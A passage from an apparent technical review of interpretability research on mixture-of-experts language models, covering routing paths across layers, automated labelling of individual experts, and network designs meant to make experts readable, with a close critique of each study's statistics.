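Designers can also try to shape the paths. Gu and colleagues, who ran the comparison with frozen random routers, designed PathMoE to do this. An ordinary model has a separate router matrix for each layer, but PathMoE uses the same matrix for several consecutive layers. The most successful version shares each matrix across four layers, so 24 layers have six routers. Each layer keeps its own experts. Because a block only adds its output to the hidden state, neighbouring layers receive similar hidden states, and a shared router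 will often choose the same expert numbers again, although it doesn't have to.

Gu and colleagues measure cross-layer consistency. They count how many tokens each expert in one layer shares with each expert in the next, use the Hungarian algorithm to match the experts, and renumber those in the later layer to fit. The consistency is then the average Jaccard similarity between a token's experts in neighbouring layers.

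Consistency was about 79 per cent for PathMoE and 48 per cent for the ordinary model. Each token uses 4 of 16 experts, so these figures mean that neighbouring layers share about 3.5 of the four in PathMoE and 2.6 in the ordinary model. Random choices would give about 16 per cent. Even ordinary routers are therefore far from independent, although the paper's informal derivation treats them as independent.

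High consistency means that tokens that share an expert in one layer tend to share one in the next. This works against the idea that paths are more specific than experts, because a path is more specific only if its layers divide the tokens in different ways, as in the punctuation example. If all 24 layers divided the tokens identically, there would be only 16 paths, each as broad as a single expert. PathMoE moves some way towards that extreme, so we expect it to have fewer paths, with more varied tokens on each.

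Gu and colleagues report that the tokens on each path are more concentrated in PathMoE than in the comparison model. Their word clouds for a few representative paths show specialisation in punctuation, people's names, verbs of speech such as "said", or expressions of time. Both kinds of model had such paths. Because the categories come from word lists and word endings, these examples can't show whether a path follows a word's meaning or just its form.

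PathMoE also performed better. Perplexity fell from 12.91 to 12.29 in a model with 0.9 billion parameters. Average accuracy on eight tests rose from 47.5 to 49.6 per cent, but that comparison changes two things at once, because the researchers removed the balancing penalty from PathMoE and kept it in the ordinary model. An appendix gives all four combinations:

| Routers | With balancing penalty | Without |
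|---|---|---|
| One per layer | 47.5% | 48.0% |
| One per four layers | 48.1% | 49.6% |

Sharing routers alone added 0.6 points with the penalty and 1.6 without it. In a larger model with 16.2 billion parameters, where neither version used the penalty, it added almost 2 points on average over 12 tests.

To test how much the models depend on the choice of expert, Gu and colleagues randomly shuffled the expert numbers in each layer, so that tokens went to the wrong experts. Perplexity rose by 5,328 per cent in the ordinary model and by 237 per cent in PathMoE. (The paper prints the first figure as 5.328 per cent, but it gives the ratio between the two as 22.5, so the point must be a thousands separator.) Starting from the perplexities above, these increases would bring perplexity to about 700 for the ordinary model and 41 for PathMoE.

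They describe this as greater robustness and suggest that each of PathMoE's experts learns more widely distributed representations. The result is mixed for someone who wants to learn about the model from its routes. PathMoE's routes are more regular, but if sending tokens to the wrong experts does less damage, the experts within a layer are probably more alike, and knowing which one ran is less informative about what the model computed.

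### How many paths the tokens take

Gu and colleagues argue that tokens naturally cluster into a small fraction of the possible paths. They define the frequency of a path e as the share of tokens that take it, and summarise the frequencies by their entropy:

$$\text{freq}(e) = \frac{\text{number of tokens with path } e}{N}, \qquad H = -\sum_{e} \text{freq}(e) \log_2 \text{freq}(e)$$

Four tokens have a path entropy of 2 bits if each takes a different path, and 1 bit if they split evenly between two paths. In general, if the entropy is H bits, 2<sup>H</sup> is the number of equally common paths that would give the same entropy.

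With 24 layers and 16 experts, about 10<sup>29</sup> paths are possible, and the tokens used only a few million of them. But a sample of 7.18 million tokens can't use more than 7.18 million paths, so the fraction would be tiny however the model routed them. The number of tokens per path is more informative:

| | One router per layer | One router per four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct paths | 6.26 million | 5.11 million |
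| Path entropy | 22.20 bits | 21.14 bits |
| Highest entropy possible with 7.18 million tokens | 22.78 bits | 22.78 bits |
| Tokens alone on their path | at least 74% | at least 42% |
| Tokens that keep their top expert in the next layer, after relabelling | 62% | 86% |

The fourth row is calculated from the first. In the ordinary model, 7.18 million tokens follow 6.26 million different paths. If s million of those paths have one token each and the rest have at least two, then s + 2 × (6.26 − s) can't exceed 7.18, so s is at least 5.35. This means that at most about a quarter of the tokens in the ordinary model share their path with another token, compared with at most 58 per cent in PathMoE.

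The repeated paths show some structure. If each layer chose experts uniformly at random, almost certainly no two of the 7.18 million tokens would take the same path. However, passages repeated on the web, such as copyright notices, also produce repeated paths, because identical text is routed identically.

The sample size also limits the measured entropy. For N tokens it can be at most log<sub>2</sub> N, reached when every token has its own path. Here the maximum is 22.78 bits, and the ordinary model comes within 0.6 bits of it, so its true path entropy may be much higher. The last row of the table gives a rough upper limit. If 62 per cent of tokens keep their relabelled expert from one layer to the next, and the rest spread evenly over the other 15 experts, each further layer adds 2.4 bits. Over 24 layers that makes about 60 bits, compared with about 31 for PathMoE.

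The true values probably lie between the measured entropies and these limits. PathMoE seems to have more concentrated paths, but a difference of one bit isn't enough to support Gu and colleagues' conclusion that it halves the effective number of paths. The paper also lists 11 per cent lower routing entropy among PathMoE's benefits, but that is a separate measure of how unevenly each token spreads its choices over the relabelled experts.

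Shorter bands of layers would be a fairer test. Four layers with 16 experts each allow 65,536 paths, so 7.18 million tokens would average at least about 110 per path. Researchers could then estimate the entropy properly and check whether the tokens on a typical path, not just a selected one, have something in common. In gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer, three layers would allow 32,768 paths, with about 300 tokens for each in the sample of Ye and colleagues. By adding one layer at a time, researchers could also find the length at which the groups become coherent and how many tokens still share a path at that point.

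### A model limited to 500 paths

Gu and colleagues also tried limiting the number of paths directly. They trained a PathMoE model for 5,000 steps, or 1.25 per cent of the run, and listed its most common paths. Then they continued training while allowing only the top 10, 100 or 500. Average accuracy on the eight tests was 46.2 per cent with 10 paths, 48.2 with 100 and 48.9 with 500, compared with 48.7 without a limit. The 0.2-point difference between 500 paths and no limit is smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.3 that the paper gives for another comparison.

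They take this as a sign that the model naturally concentrates on a moderate number of specialised paths, but the unrestricted PathMoE model used more than 5 million paths on the test text, which suggests otherwise. The experiment does show that a model can learn to work with only 500 paths, much as Hash Layer's experts adapted to a random assignment of words. Training with 500 random paths would show whether it matters that the paths were the most common ones early on.

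The experiment may be more useful for inspection than Gu and colleagues suggest. A person could look at the tokens on each of 500 paths and try to describe them, which would be impossible with 5 million. Every token would also share its path with many others, so the sampling problem would disappear. The paper gives only test scores for these models, not what the 500 paths contain.

### Whether the same paths return in a second training run

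No published study seems to have tested whether expert paths in a language model recur after retraining. *MoE Pretraining* counts changed routing decisions one layer at a time and does not compare routing between seeds. Tang and colleagues matched experts across seeds, also layer by layer, but in an image model. Cook and colleagues compared separate runs of their small networks, but they measured how much computation each task's route used, not the sequence of experts.

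Whole paths would probably be much less stable than single routing decisions. If a token's top expert had a 90 per cent chance of matching at each layer, independently of the other layers, a nine-layer path would match for 39 per cent of tokens and a 24-layer path for 8 per cent. For sets of four experts, Xin found far less agreement than that, even between runs that differed only in rounding. Xin advises anyone who wants to interpret specific experts to keep the training layout fixed or save a table of the routing.

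Comparing paths by expert number would also require relabelling the experts separately in every layer. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* showed that several matchings often work about equally well, and a wrong match in one layer would mislabel every path through the mismatched experts.

Comparing pairs of tokens would avoid the relabelling. Researchers could take pairs that share a path over a few layers in one run and count how many also share a path over the same layers in another. If "overseas" and 海外 share a path in both runs, the pair counts as a match whatever numbers their experts have. Researchers would need to subtract the agreement expected by chance and leave out pairs of the same word, since those would often share a path in any run.

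## Explaining single experts in words

A token can take millions of different paths through a language model, but a single layer has at most a few hundred experts, so it is feasible to describe each one, especially if another language model writes the descriptions. Two teams did this in 2026 and came to different conclusions. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee argue that most experts have a narrow task that a short label can capture. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy and colleagues argue that a typical expert serves many unrelated purposes, so a short label misses most of them.

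### Looking for a concept in a single neuron

An expert's neurons are the values it computes between its input and its output. Herbst and colleagues first tested whether these neurons are less polysemantic than those in dense models. They used k-sparse probing, which measures how well a simple classifier can recognise a concept from only k neurons. If the classifier needs dozens of neurons rather than one, the concept is spread across them instead of having a neuron of its own.

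The test covered 58 concepts, including parts of speech, loops in program code and superscripts in LaTeX (a markup language for mathematical documents). For each one, the researchers collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of the concept. They ranked neurons by how much their average activation differed between the two halves and kept the top k, with k between 1 and 64. They then trained the classifier on three-quarters of the tokens and tested it on the rest. In mixture-of-experts models, they did this separately for every expert, using only the tokens that the router sent to it. A model's result for a concept is the F1 score of its best layer or expert.

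The six mixture-of-experts models generally scored higher than the dense models of similar active size, and the gap was largest with a single neuron. OLMoE also scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model with about the same total number of parameters. Among the mixture-of-experts models, Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored lowest, and models that run about a sixteenth, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored highest. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparser routing makes neurons more monosemantic.

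But the search itself gives sparser models an advantage. They have more experts to choose the best result from, and each expert receives fewer of the 5,000 tokens, so luck has a larger effect on its score. The last column below shows the best accuracy we would expect if every classifier were really right 90 per cent of the time and the load were even:

| Model | Layers or experts searched | Test tokens for each | Best accuracy expected by luck |
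|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B (dense) | 16 | 1,250 | 91% |
| Mixtral | 256 | about 310 | 94% |
| OLMoE | 1,024 | about 160 | 97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | about 80 | 100% |

Luck alone could produce the ranking of models that the researchers found, unless they picked the best expert on separate tokens. They could check this by dividing a dense layer's neurons into 64 random groups, giving each group a random eighth of the tokens, and running the same search.

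Routing may also raise a classifier's F1 score by changing the proportion of tokens that are examples of the concept. Suppose 90 per cent of the tokens that reach an expert are examples. A classifier that always predicts the concept then has an F1 score of 0.95 without using any neuron. On the balanced tokens of a dense model, the same classifier would score 0.67. Rebalancing each expert's tokens after routing would remove this difference.

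### Are neurons in dense models hard to read?

The comparison relies on the common view that neurons in dense models are polysemantic. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. Several researchers challenged this view in 2026.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in the dense model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A neuron has two poles, one for positive and one for negative activations. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the counts preliminary, and also describes dense and mixture-of-experts models as "roughly similar" in this respect, which conflicts with the large gap that Herbst and colleagues report.

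Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This leaves open how often a neuron contributes one concept on one input and an unrelated concept on another. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation as the features of sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had adopted instead of neurons.

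Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep their loss within 2.9 per cent of normal, a limit taken from the essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Larger models needed more neurons, though these were a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if most neurons have one clear job, explaining what a large model does with a single token could mean examining a great many of them.

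If Cammarata is right, the low scores of dense models need another explanation. Their neurons may represent narrower concepts than those on the researchers' list. A dense layer could have one neuron for exponents, another for footnote marks and a third for the charges of ions. Each would respond to one clear concept, but none would respond to superscripts in general. In an expert that received only algebra, the exponent neuron might respond to every superscript in the input. K-sparse probing can't distinguish this effect from a real difference in polysemanticity.

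### Labels for a thousand experts

Herbst and colleagues then described whole experts. They wanted examples in which an expert had a large effect, and the routing weight alone doesn't show this, because a chosen expert can still produce an output close to zero. They therefore ranked tokens by the size of what the expert adds to the hidden state:

$$\text{impact}_e(h) = w_e \, \| F_e(h) \|$$

Here w<sub>e</sub> is the routing weight and F<sub>e</sub>(h) is the expert's output. The researchers took 2 million tokens from the Pile in 32-token snippets and, for each expert, kept the 40 snippets with the highest peaks. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview 20 of these snippets and the vocabulary items that the expert's output favoured most, and had it write a label of 3 to 12 words. To score the label, they gave the same model 10 of the remaining snippets and 10 from other experts in the layer,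 and had it identify which ones fitted the label.

They labelled about a thousand experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9. These are some of the labels, shortened:

| Expert | Label | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Closes LaTeX expressions with braces and formatting marks | 1.00 |
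| OLMoE, layer 9, expert 60 | Names and places from non-Western cultures | 0.88 |
| OLMoE, layer 14, expert 59 | Rules and characters in role-playing games | 0.82 |
| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 10 | Verbs of achievement and overcoming | 0.18 |

The researchers conclude that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks. By their account, the first expert in the table tracks nested expressions and promotes the braces that close them, rather than covering mathematics or LaTeX as a whole.

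The last label failed because it was too narrow. The expert promotes many kinds of verbs, but the explainer based its label on a few striking ones, such as "defeat" and "prevail", so the scorer accepted only one of the ten real examples.

A good score doesn't guarantee that a label is right either. Herbst and colleagues looked more closely at expert 60 in layer 9 and found that it responds to letter patterns such as "iy" and "uru", which are common in the names it processes. It also ran on the name of the website GuruFocus. The label described where these patterns often occur, which was enough to identify most of the examples.

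Other labels are too vague to tell experts apart. In layer 4 of ERNIE, more than 20 of the 64 labels describe fragments of words, usually in names or technical terms.

The researchers tested whether experts affect the output as their labels imply by generating 20 short texts for each of 30 OLMoE experts. Each text had a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". They then ranked the layer's experts by how much each directly raised the score of the target word. In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. When the text was written for a different expert, the router didn't choose the labelled expert 80 per cent of the time.

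Both results are weaker than they sound. Only eight experts per layer run for each token, so any expert that runs and raises the target's score is automatically in the top eight. With an even load, an expert would be idle 87.5 per cent of the time, so 80 per cent is no better than chance. The more useful findings are that the router consistently chose the labelled expert on its own texts and that this expert sometimes ranked first. The test measures only direct contributions to the output. The researchers recommend checking labels by switching experts off, but they didn't do this.

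### One domain or many unrelated ones

Lasy and colleagues start from the fact that text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts. They call these categories micro-domains. Within medicine, for example, anatomy, diseases and medical procedures could each be one. Every expert must handle several micro-domains, and two hypotheses differ on which ones end up together:

- According to the domain specialisation hypothesis, similar micro-domains share an expert. Anatomy, diseases and procedures would go to the same one, and we could call it the medical expert.
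- According to the superposed specialisation hypothesis, an expert handles micro-domains that have little to do with each other. In one of the researchers' examples, an expert runs on both C/C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

They give two arguments for the superposed hypothesis. The first is that giving one expert unrelated topics reduces interference. Anatomy and diseases often come up together, so an expert that handled both would often have to process them at once with the same neurons. Preprocessor directives and spices hardly ever occur together, so one expert can learn a separate computation for each with little risk of confusing them.

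They also argue that balancing load over small batches discourages routing by subject, so each expert ends up with part of medicine and part of code. OLMoE's batches have 4 million tokens, which surely cover many subjects, so this argument applies to OLMoE only if training balances the load over smaller groups of tokens. If the argument is right, experts should also be more coherent in models that balance over whole batches, as Qwen3 reportedly does. Lasy and colleagues didn't test Qwen3, but its labels scored highest in the study by Herbst and colleagues, who credit its sparse routing. Comparing models that differ only in how they balance load would separate the effect of load balancing from that of sparse routing.

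### The twenty features that best predict an expert

Lasy and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to find out which micro-domains an expert handles. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to match a model's hidden state as closely as possible with a weighted sum of directions, called features. For each token, it can use only a few features from a very long list. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable concept, such as injuries or electronic components.

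The autoencoders for OLMoE have 32,768 features and use 32 per token. Those for gpt-oss-20b have 131,072 and use 64 or 128. The features contain a lot of information about routing. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, a simple classifier given these features predicted each expert's selection with an average F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.30 when predicting from the token alone.

For the main test, the researchers took the 20 features that best predict each expert and had a language model describe them. They sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters and counted how many clusters each expert's features fell into. If an expert had one coherent domain, they argue, the answer should be 1. The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. If features fell into 50 equally large clusters at random, the expected number would be

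$$50 \left( 1 - \left( \tfrac{49}{50} \right)^{20} \right) \approx 16.6$$

An expert's features are therefore more closely related than randomly selected features, but they still cover many topics. Lasy and colleagues take this as evidence for the superposed hypothesis.

Both ends of this scale are uncertain. A prediction of 1 is too strict, because a broad domain such as medicine could easily occupy several of the 50 clusters. The chance figure of 16.6 is too high if the clusters differ in size. If five large clusters contained half of all features and the other 45 shared the rest, chance would give 13.4, which is not far above the results. Shuffling the features between experts would give the correct chance figure for the real clusters.

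A rule that assigns each feature to at most one expert may also affect the count. The researchers introduced it to highlight the differences between experts. But gpt-oss-20b runs four experts per layer for each token, so one feature can help select several of them. Suppose experts 3 and 7 both specialise in medicine and depend on the same 20 medical features. If expert 3 scores slightly higher on all of them, all 20 are assigned to it. Expert 7's list is then left with features that matter less for selecting it, so it appears to have no medical specialisation and the count is too high.

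The rule could also make the count too low. Without it, the lists might contain general features, such as those for punctuation or common words, that support many experts and have little to do with an expert's main domain. Removing them would make the list look more coherent. We can't tell which effect is larger without repeating the count with shared features allowed. The top 20 features also count equally, so a weak feature in twentieth place can add as much to the total as the strongest.

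A more basic difficulty is that descriptions of features tend to mention topics, while an expert may specialise in an operation. An expert that closed brackets in LaTeX, C code and legal citations would perform one operation, but its features could fall into three clusters. Lasy and colleagues say they don't know whether experts group tokens that have similar content or tokens that need similar processing.

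They also cite the fact that routing predictions improve when the classifier can use more features per token. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, the F1 score rose from 0.28 with one feature to 0.79 with 128. But describing a single token may take many features, including its grammatical role, language and subject, and an expert with a single domain could depend on all of these at once.

### How RouterInterp writes an explanation

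RouterInterp turns the features into a description of when the router selects an expert. It works in three steps.

The first is to choose features. For each token, the method calculates how far an expert's score g<sub>e</sub> is above or below the score it needs to be selected. This threshold τ<sub>e</sub> is the k-th highest score among the other experts:

$$m_e = g_e - \tau_e$$

It then estimates how much each active feature contributes to this margin. If z<sub>f</sub> is the strength of feature f and d<sub>f</sub> its direction in the hidden state, the contribution is approximately

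$$c_{e,f} = z_f \; d_f \cdot \nabla m_e$$

where ∇m<sub>e</sub> gives the effect on the margin of a small change in the hidden state. If an expert has a score of 2.0 and the threshold is 1.7, its margin is 0.3. A feature that contributes 0.5 is then decisive, because without it the margin would be about −0.2 and the expert would not run. The method averages the positive contributions over tokens that went to the expert, subtracts the same average for tokens that didn't, and keeps the 45 features with the largest difference.

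Next, RouterInterp collects two sets of passages in which each feature is active, one where the router selected the expert and one where it did not. Comparing the two sets helps when a feature supports an expert only in certain contexts.

Finally, a language model (Claude Sonnet 5) reads these passages, grouped by feature, and writes one description. It is instructed to merge groups that show the same pattern and keep unrelated groups separate. For expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the description lists injuries such as bruises, technical and structured writing, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

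To score a description, the researchers give it to another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with 100 new passages. The expert ran somewhere in 15 of them and nowhere in the other 85. Highlighting marks the tokens that went to the expert in the 15 passages and random tokens in the rest. The scorer rates from 0 to 4 how well the highlighted tokens and their context fit the description, and a rating of 2 or more counts as a yes. The explanation score is the F1 score of these answers, averaged over experts and layers:

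| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the 100 tokens most often sent to the expert | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |

Some of the gain over the token list comes simply from having a language model write the description. On gpt-oss-20b, a language model's description based on common pairs of neighbouring tokens scored 0.417, and so did one based on full passages without the features.

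### What a score of 0.49 leaves unexplained

With one version of the autoencoders for gpt-oss-20b, the scorer used the description to identify 64 per cent of the passages in which the expert ran, and 47 per cent of its yes answers were correct. In a typical set of 100 passages, it would find about 10 of the 15 in which the expert ran and wrongly flag about 11 of the other 85.

One likely reason is the breadth of descriptions such as expert 2's. "Technical and structured writing" includes code, mathematics, legal citations and medical terms, which together make up a large part of the Pile. A description this broad matches many real cases but also produces many false alarms.

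Putting the features into words also seems to lose a good deal of information. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the classifier that used the features directly reached 0.73, while the written explanations scored about 0.46. The two scores aren't quite comparable, because the classifier was tested on every token and the explanations only on whole passages.

The wording is also open to interpretation, so even a careful reader can't always tell whether a passage fits. Two people who did the scorer's task on 150 examples agreed on 81 per cent of them. The scorer agreed with people on 86 per cent, so it seems to be an adequate substitute for a human judge.

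Passages in which the expert processes no tokens may also be unusual. If an expert processed a random eighth of all tokens, it would be absent from only 1.4 per cent of 32-token passages. In practice, such passages are more common because neighbouring tokens tend to share experts, but they probably still differ from average text. The score therefore doesn't measure how well a description can pick out an expert's tokens within an ordinary passage.

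Even a perfect score would explain only when an expert runs, not what it computes or whether the model needs it.

The 0.49 also can't be compared directly with the 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues report for most experts. Half of their test snippets were positive, so always answering yes would score 0.67. With the same rates of hits and false alarms, RouterInterp's descriptions would score about 0.72 on an evenly split test. Herbst and colleagues' positive snippets were also easier, because they came from the expert's strongest peaks. In the stricter test of Lasy and colleagues, their method did worse than a list of tokens on OLMoE, and 19 per cent of its descriptions there were so narrow that they scored zero.

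### Where the two studies really disagree

The neuron results of Herbst and colleagues are compatible with superposed specialisation. An expert could have some neurons that respond only to bruises and others that respond only to diodes, so that each neuron is monosemantic but the expert as a whole is not. To conclude from monosemantic neurons that experts are monosemantic too, Herbst and colleagues also assume that the router sends each expert a coherent family of inputs. Lasy and colleagues reject this assumption.

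The studies also look at different parts of an expert's work. If OLMoE's load is roughly even, the expert that closes LaTeX braces processes about an eighth of all tokens, but closing braces make up a far smaller share of the Pile. On most of its tokens, then, the expert must either do something else or contribute very little. We can't tell which from its label, because the label is based on only the 40 strongest of 62,500 snippets. RouterInterp has the opposite limitation, because it counts every token that the router sends to an expert, including those on which the expert's output is close to zero. The same expert could therefore look like a specialist in the first study and a generalist in the second.

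Herbst and colleagues have another argument for fine-grained tasks. They sorted the vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens and measured how far the tokens that each expert promotes differ from the layer's average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the brace-closing expert, the result was 0.05 with 10 broad clusters and 0.35 with 5,000 narrow ones. They found the same tendency across the later layers and concluded that these experts have precise tasks, not broad domains. But an expert that promoted closing braces, names of spices and Iranian place names would produce a similar pattern, because its tokens would be scattered over the broad clusters but concentrated in a few narrow ones. The measure can therefore rule out a broad domain, but it can't show whether an expert has one narrow task or several.

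If single experts turn out to have many tasks, Lasy and colleagues suggest that paths across layers, or models with many more experts, may be easier to describe. A direct test would be to add up an expert's impact over all the tokens it processes and calculate what share comes from tokens that fit its label. If closing LaTeX braces accounted for 80 per cent of expert 17's total impact, the label would be a fair summary, but at 5 per cent it would describe only a small part of what the expert does.

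## Networks designed to have readable experts

Herbst et al. and Lasy et al. tried to label experts in models that were not designed to be readable. Other teams have changed the experts, the router or the training to make the experts easier to understand.

### One direction in, one direction out

The simplest possible expert has a single neuron. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* describes language models of about 80 million parameters with 1,024 such experts in each of eight layers. Expert e reads the hidden state along one direction a<sub>e</sub> and writes along another, b<sub>e</sub>:

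$$F_e(h) = \mathrm{SiLU}(a_e \cdot h)\, b_e, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Researchers call this a rank-one expert. It adds a fixed vector scaled by an amount that depends on the token. That amount is 1.76 when a<sub>e</sub> · h is 2 and −0.24 when a<sub>e</sub> · h is −2, so the expert mostly pushes the hidden state in one direction.

This makes an expert's output easy to translate into words. Multiplying b<sub>e</sub> by the matrix that computes the model's next-token scores shows which tokens the expert promotes. One expert promotes "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome", and another promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier". The translation ignores what later layers do with the output, so it is most reliable for experts near the end of the network.

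The router turns the 1,024 numbers of the hidden state into a position p with only 64 numbers, scaled to length one. Each expert has a centroid c<sub>e</sub> in the same space, also of length one. The score is 30 times the cosine similarity between the two:

$$g_e = 30 \, (p \cdot c_e)$$

An expert whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 20 times the other's weight. One version of the network runs the 12 experts with the highest scores. Another runs four, recomputes the position and repeats this twice.

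### Most of the experts still lack a clear label

The researchers call these experts "monosemantic by construction", but a single direction can promote several unrelated groups of words. They read the ten most promoted items for all 8,192 experts and sorted them by eye:

| What the expert promotes | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Words from one clear category | 15% |
| Words unlike those it reads, such as suffixes after verb stems | 8% |
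| Very common tokens and formatting debris | 12% |
| A moderate mixture of topics | 65% |

The specialists fall into ten categories, including time, places, emotions and money. An automatic clustering method left 73.5 per cent of experts outside any cluster. Most experts in this network have no simple description, even though each has only one neuron.

### Steering towards an expert, blocking it and rewriting it

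The researchers then tested whether some of the labelled experts affect the output as their labels imply. They measured the relative change in the probability of words from the expert's category:

| Intervention | Category | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards the expert, median of 44 prompts | Time | +321% |
| Steering towards the expert, median of 39 prompts | Places | +56% |
| Blocking the expert | Time | −33.7% |
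| Blocking the expert | Places | −23.2% |
| Blocking the expert | Numbers | 0.0% |
| Blocking the expert | Linking words such as "moreover" | −0.4% |
| Replacing the expert's output vector | Places | −45.8% |

Steering adds the expert's centroid to the token's position and rescales the result to length one. This raises a token's similarity to the target expert from 0 to 0.71, for example. If the token had a similarity of 0.6 to another expert, whose centroid is unrelated to the target's, that similarity drops to 0.42. The target then gets almost 5,000 times as much weight as the other expert, and nearly all the weight in the layer. This would explain why steering towards two experts in one layer works badly. The effect for time words fell from +567 to +41 per cent when the researchers also steered towards a place expert in the same layer, but only to +513 per cent when the second expert was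 in a different layer.

The percentages are relative, so a rise of 321 per cent could mean an increase from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent. The 44 prompts include openings such as "The recipe calls for", where time words are probably rare without steering. A more informative result is that the probability of time words rose from 0.17 to 0.49 in one case. Steering had much less effect on some other categories, with increases of 19 per cent for legal words and 3 per cent for social words. The researchers don't report results for steering towards a random expert, which would show how much of the effect depends on the label.

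The blocking experiment included a random expert as a control, and blocking it had no effect. But only about 12 of 1,024 experts run for each token, so a random expert would be idle about 99 per cent of the time, and blocking an idle expert can't change anything. A fairer control would block a different expert that runs on the same prompt. The two results near zero in the table are also due to idle experts, which the router seldom chose on the test prompts.

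The best evidence comes from replacing an expert's output vector. Doing this to the place expert nearly halved the probability of place words and left results on the control prompts unchanged, so this expert's label predicts the effect of an intervention. The researchers tested such effects for ten categories, which cover a small part of the 8,192 experts, and caution that the effects may differ in models with billions of parameters.

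### Whether the geometry matters

The experts' labels come from their output vectors, which rank-one experts have under any router, although the researchers credit cosine routing with making experts readable from their centroids. Models with an ordinary linear router also responded to steering. We learn little from a centroid, or from a row in a linear router's matrix, until we know which tokens lie near it.

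A matched comparison supports this doubt. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, trained cosine and linear routers with the same recipe and three seeds each, using larger experts. Perplexity was 12.57 with cosine routing and 12.45 with linear routing. Three language models rated the coherence of the tokens that each of 2,041 experts handled. The average ratings for the two routers differed by less than 0.2 on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that specialisation depends on the training recipe and not on the type of router. The rating models classified 44 to 54 per cent of the experts as specialised in syntax, such as punctuation or suffixes, and 18 to 37 per cent as specialised in meaning.

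### Equivalent designs and definite roles

In a companion paper to the steering study, Ternovtsii and Bilak test whether the routing design affects how well a model predicts text. The paper's title refers to equifinality, which means reaching the same end by different routes. They compared five cosine designs that differ, for example, in how many times a token is routed within a layer. They trained each design from three seeds, and all 15 runs ended with a perplexity between 33.93 and 34.72.

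They also ran a formal equivalence test, which two designs pass if the data rule out a difference of 0.03 in loss, or about one point of perplexity. All ten pairs passed. The designs aren't identical, since their averages spread over 0.60 points while runs of one design typically varied by 0.12, but the differences are small. Other networks put them in perspective:

| Network | Perplexity |
|---|---|
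| Five cosine designs | 33.93–34.72 |
| Linear router, with 5.3 times as many routing parameters | 32.76 |
| Cosine router enlarged to match the linear one | 33.14 |
| Random centroids that training never changes | 35.03 |
| Fixed assignment by position in the text | 36.04 |
| Dense network with 12 neurons per feed-forward layer | 34.49 |
| Dense network with the same total number of parameters | 29.36 |

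Frozen random centroids do only about one point worse than the best cosine run, which fits the good results of Hash Layer's random table. Comparisons with dense networks show how much performance is lost by using these readable experts. A dense network with only 12 neurons per layer does about as well as one that selects 12 from 1,024. A dense network of equal total size does much better, though it uses about 93 times as much feed-forward computation per token.

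Many different routes can therefore work about equally well, yet a finished model can still depend heavily on the ones it was trained with. Removing all the experts raised perplexity from 33.9 to 494.5. In the design that routes each token three times per layer, forcing the later rounds to reuse the first choice raised perplexity from 34.62 to 37.26, even though the model normally chose almost the same experts in every round. Retraining may give the experts different roles, so researchers would have to label them again.

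### Assigning tasks to experts in advance

Designers could decide beforehand which expert handles which task. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) study this approach with a simple model of factual language in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*. A task consists of a table of pairs, such as (Paris, France) and (Madrid, Spain), and a set of sentence templates, such as "★ is in ★". Filling the templates with the pairs gives the sentences the network must learn.

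Their main theorem concerns a transformer with one layer, two attention heads and one expert per task. It states that some setting of the weights sends every sentence to its task's expert and puts nearly all the probability on valid next words. If templates have at most L words and tables fewer than N pairs, the expert for a task with T templates needs at most

$$L\,T + N$$

neurons. With five templates of up to ten words and about 200 pairs, that is about 250.

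In the proof, one attention head encodes the template so far and the other encodes the subject. The router uses only the template encoding. In the chosen expert, one block of neurons memorises how the templates continue and another memorises the table.

As stated, the theorem is too general, because sentences from different tasks can begin the same way. The paper's examples include "Paris is in France" and "English is spoken widely in Canada". After two words, both templates read "★ is", and the router in the proof ignores the subject, so it routes both the same way. The construction works only once the template words identify the task. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

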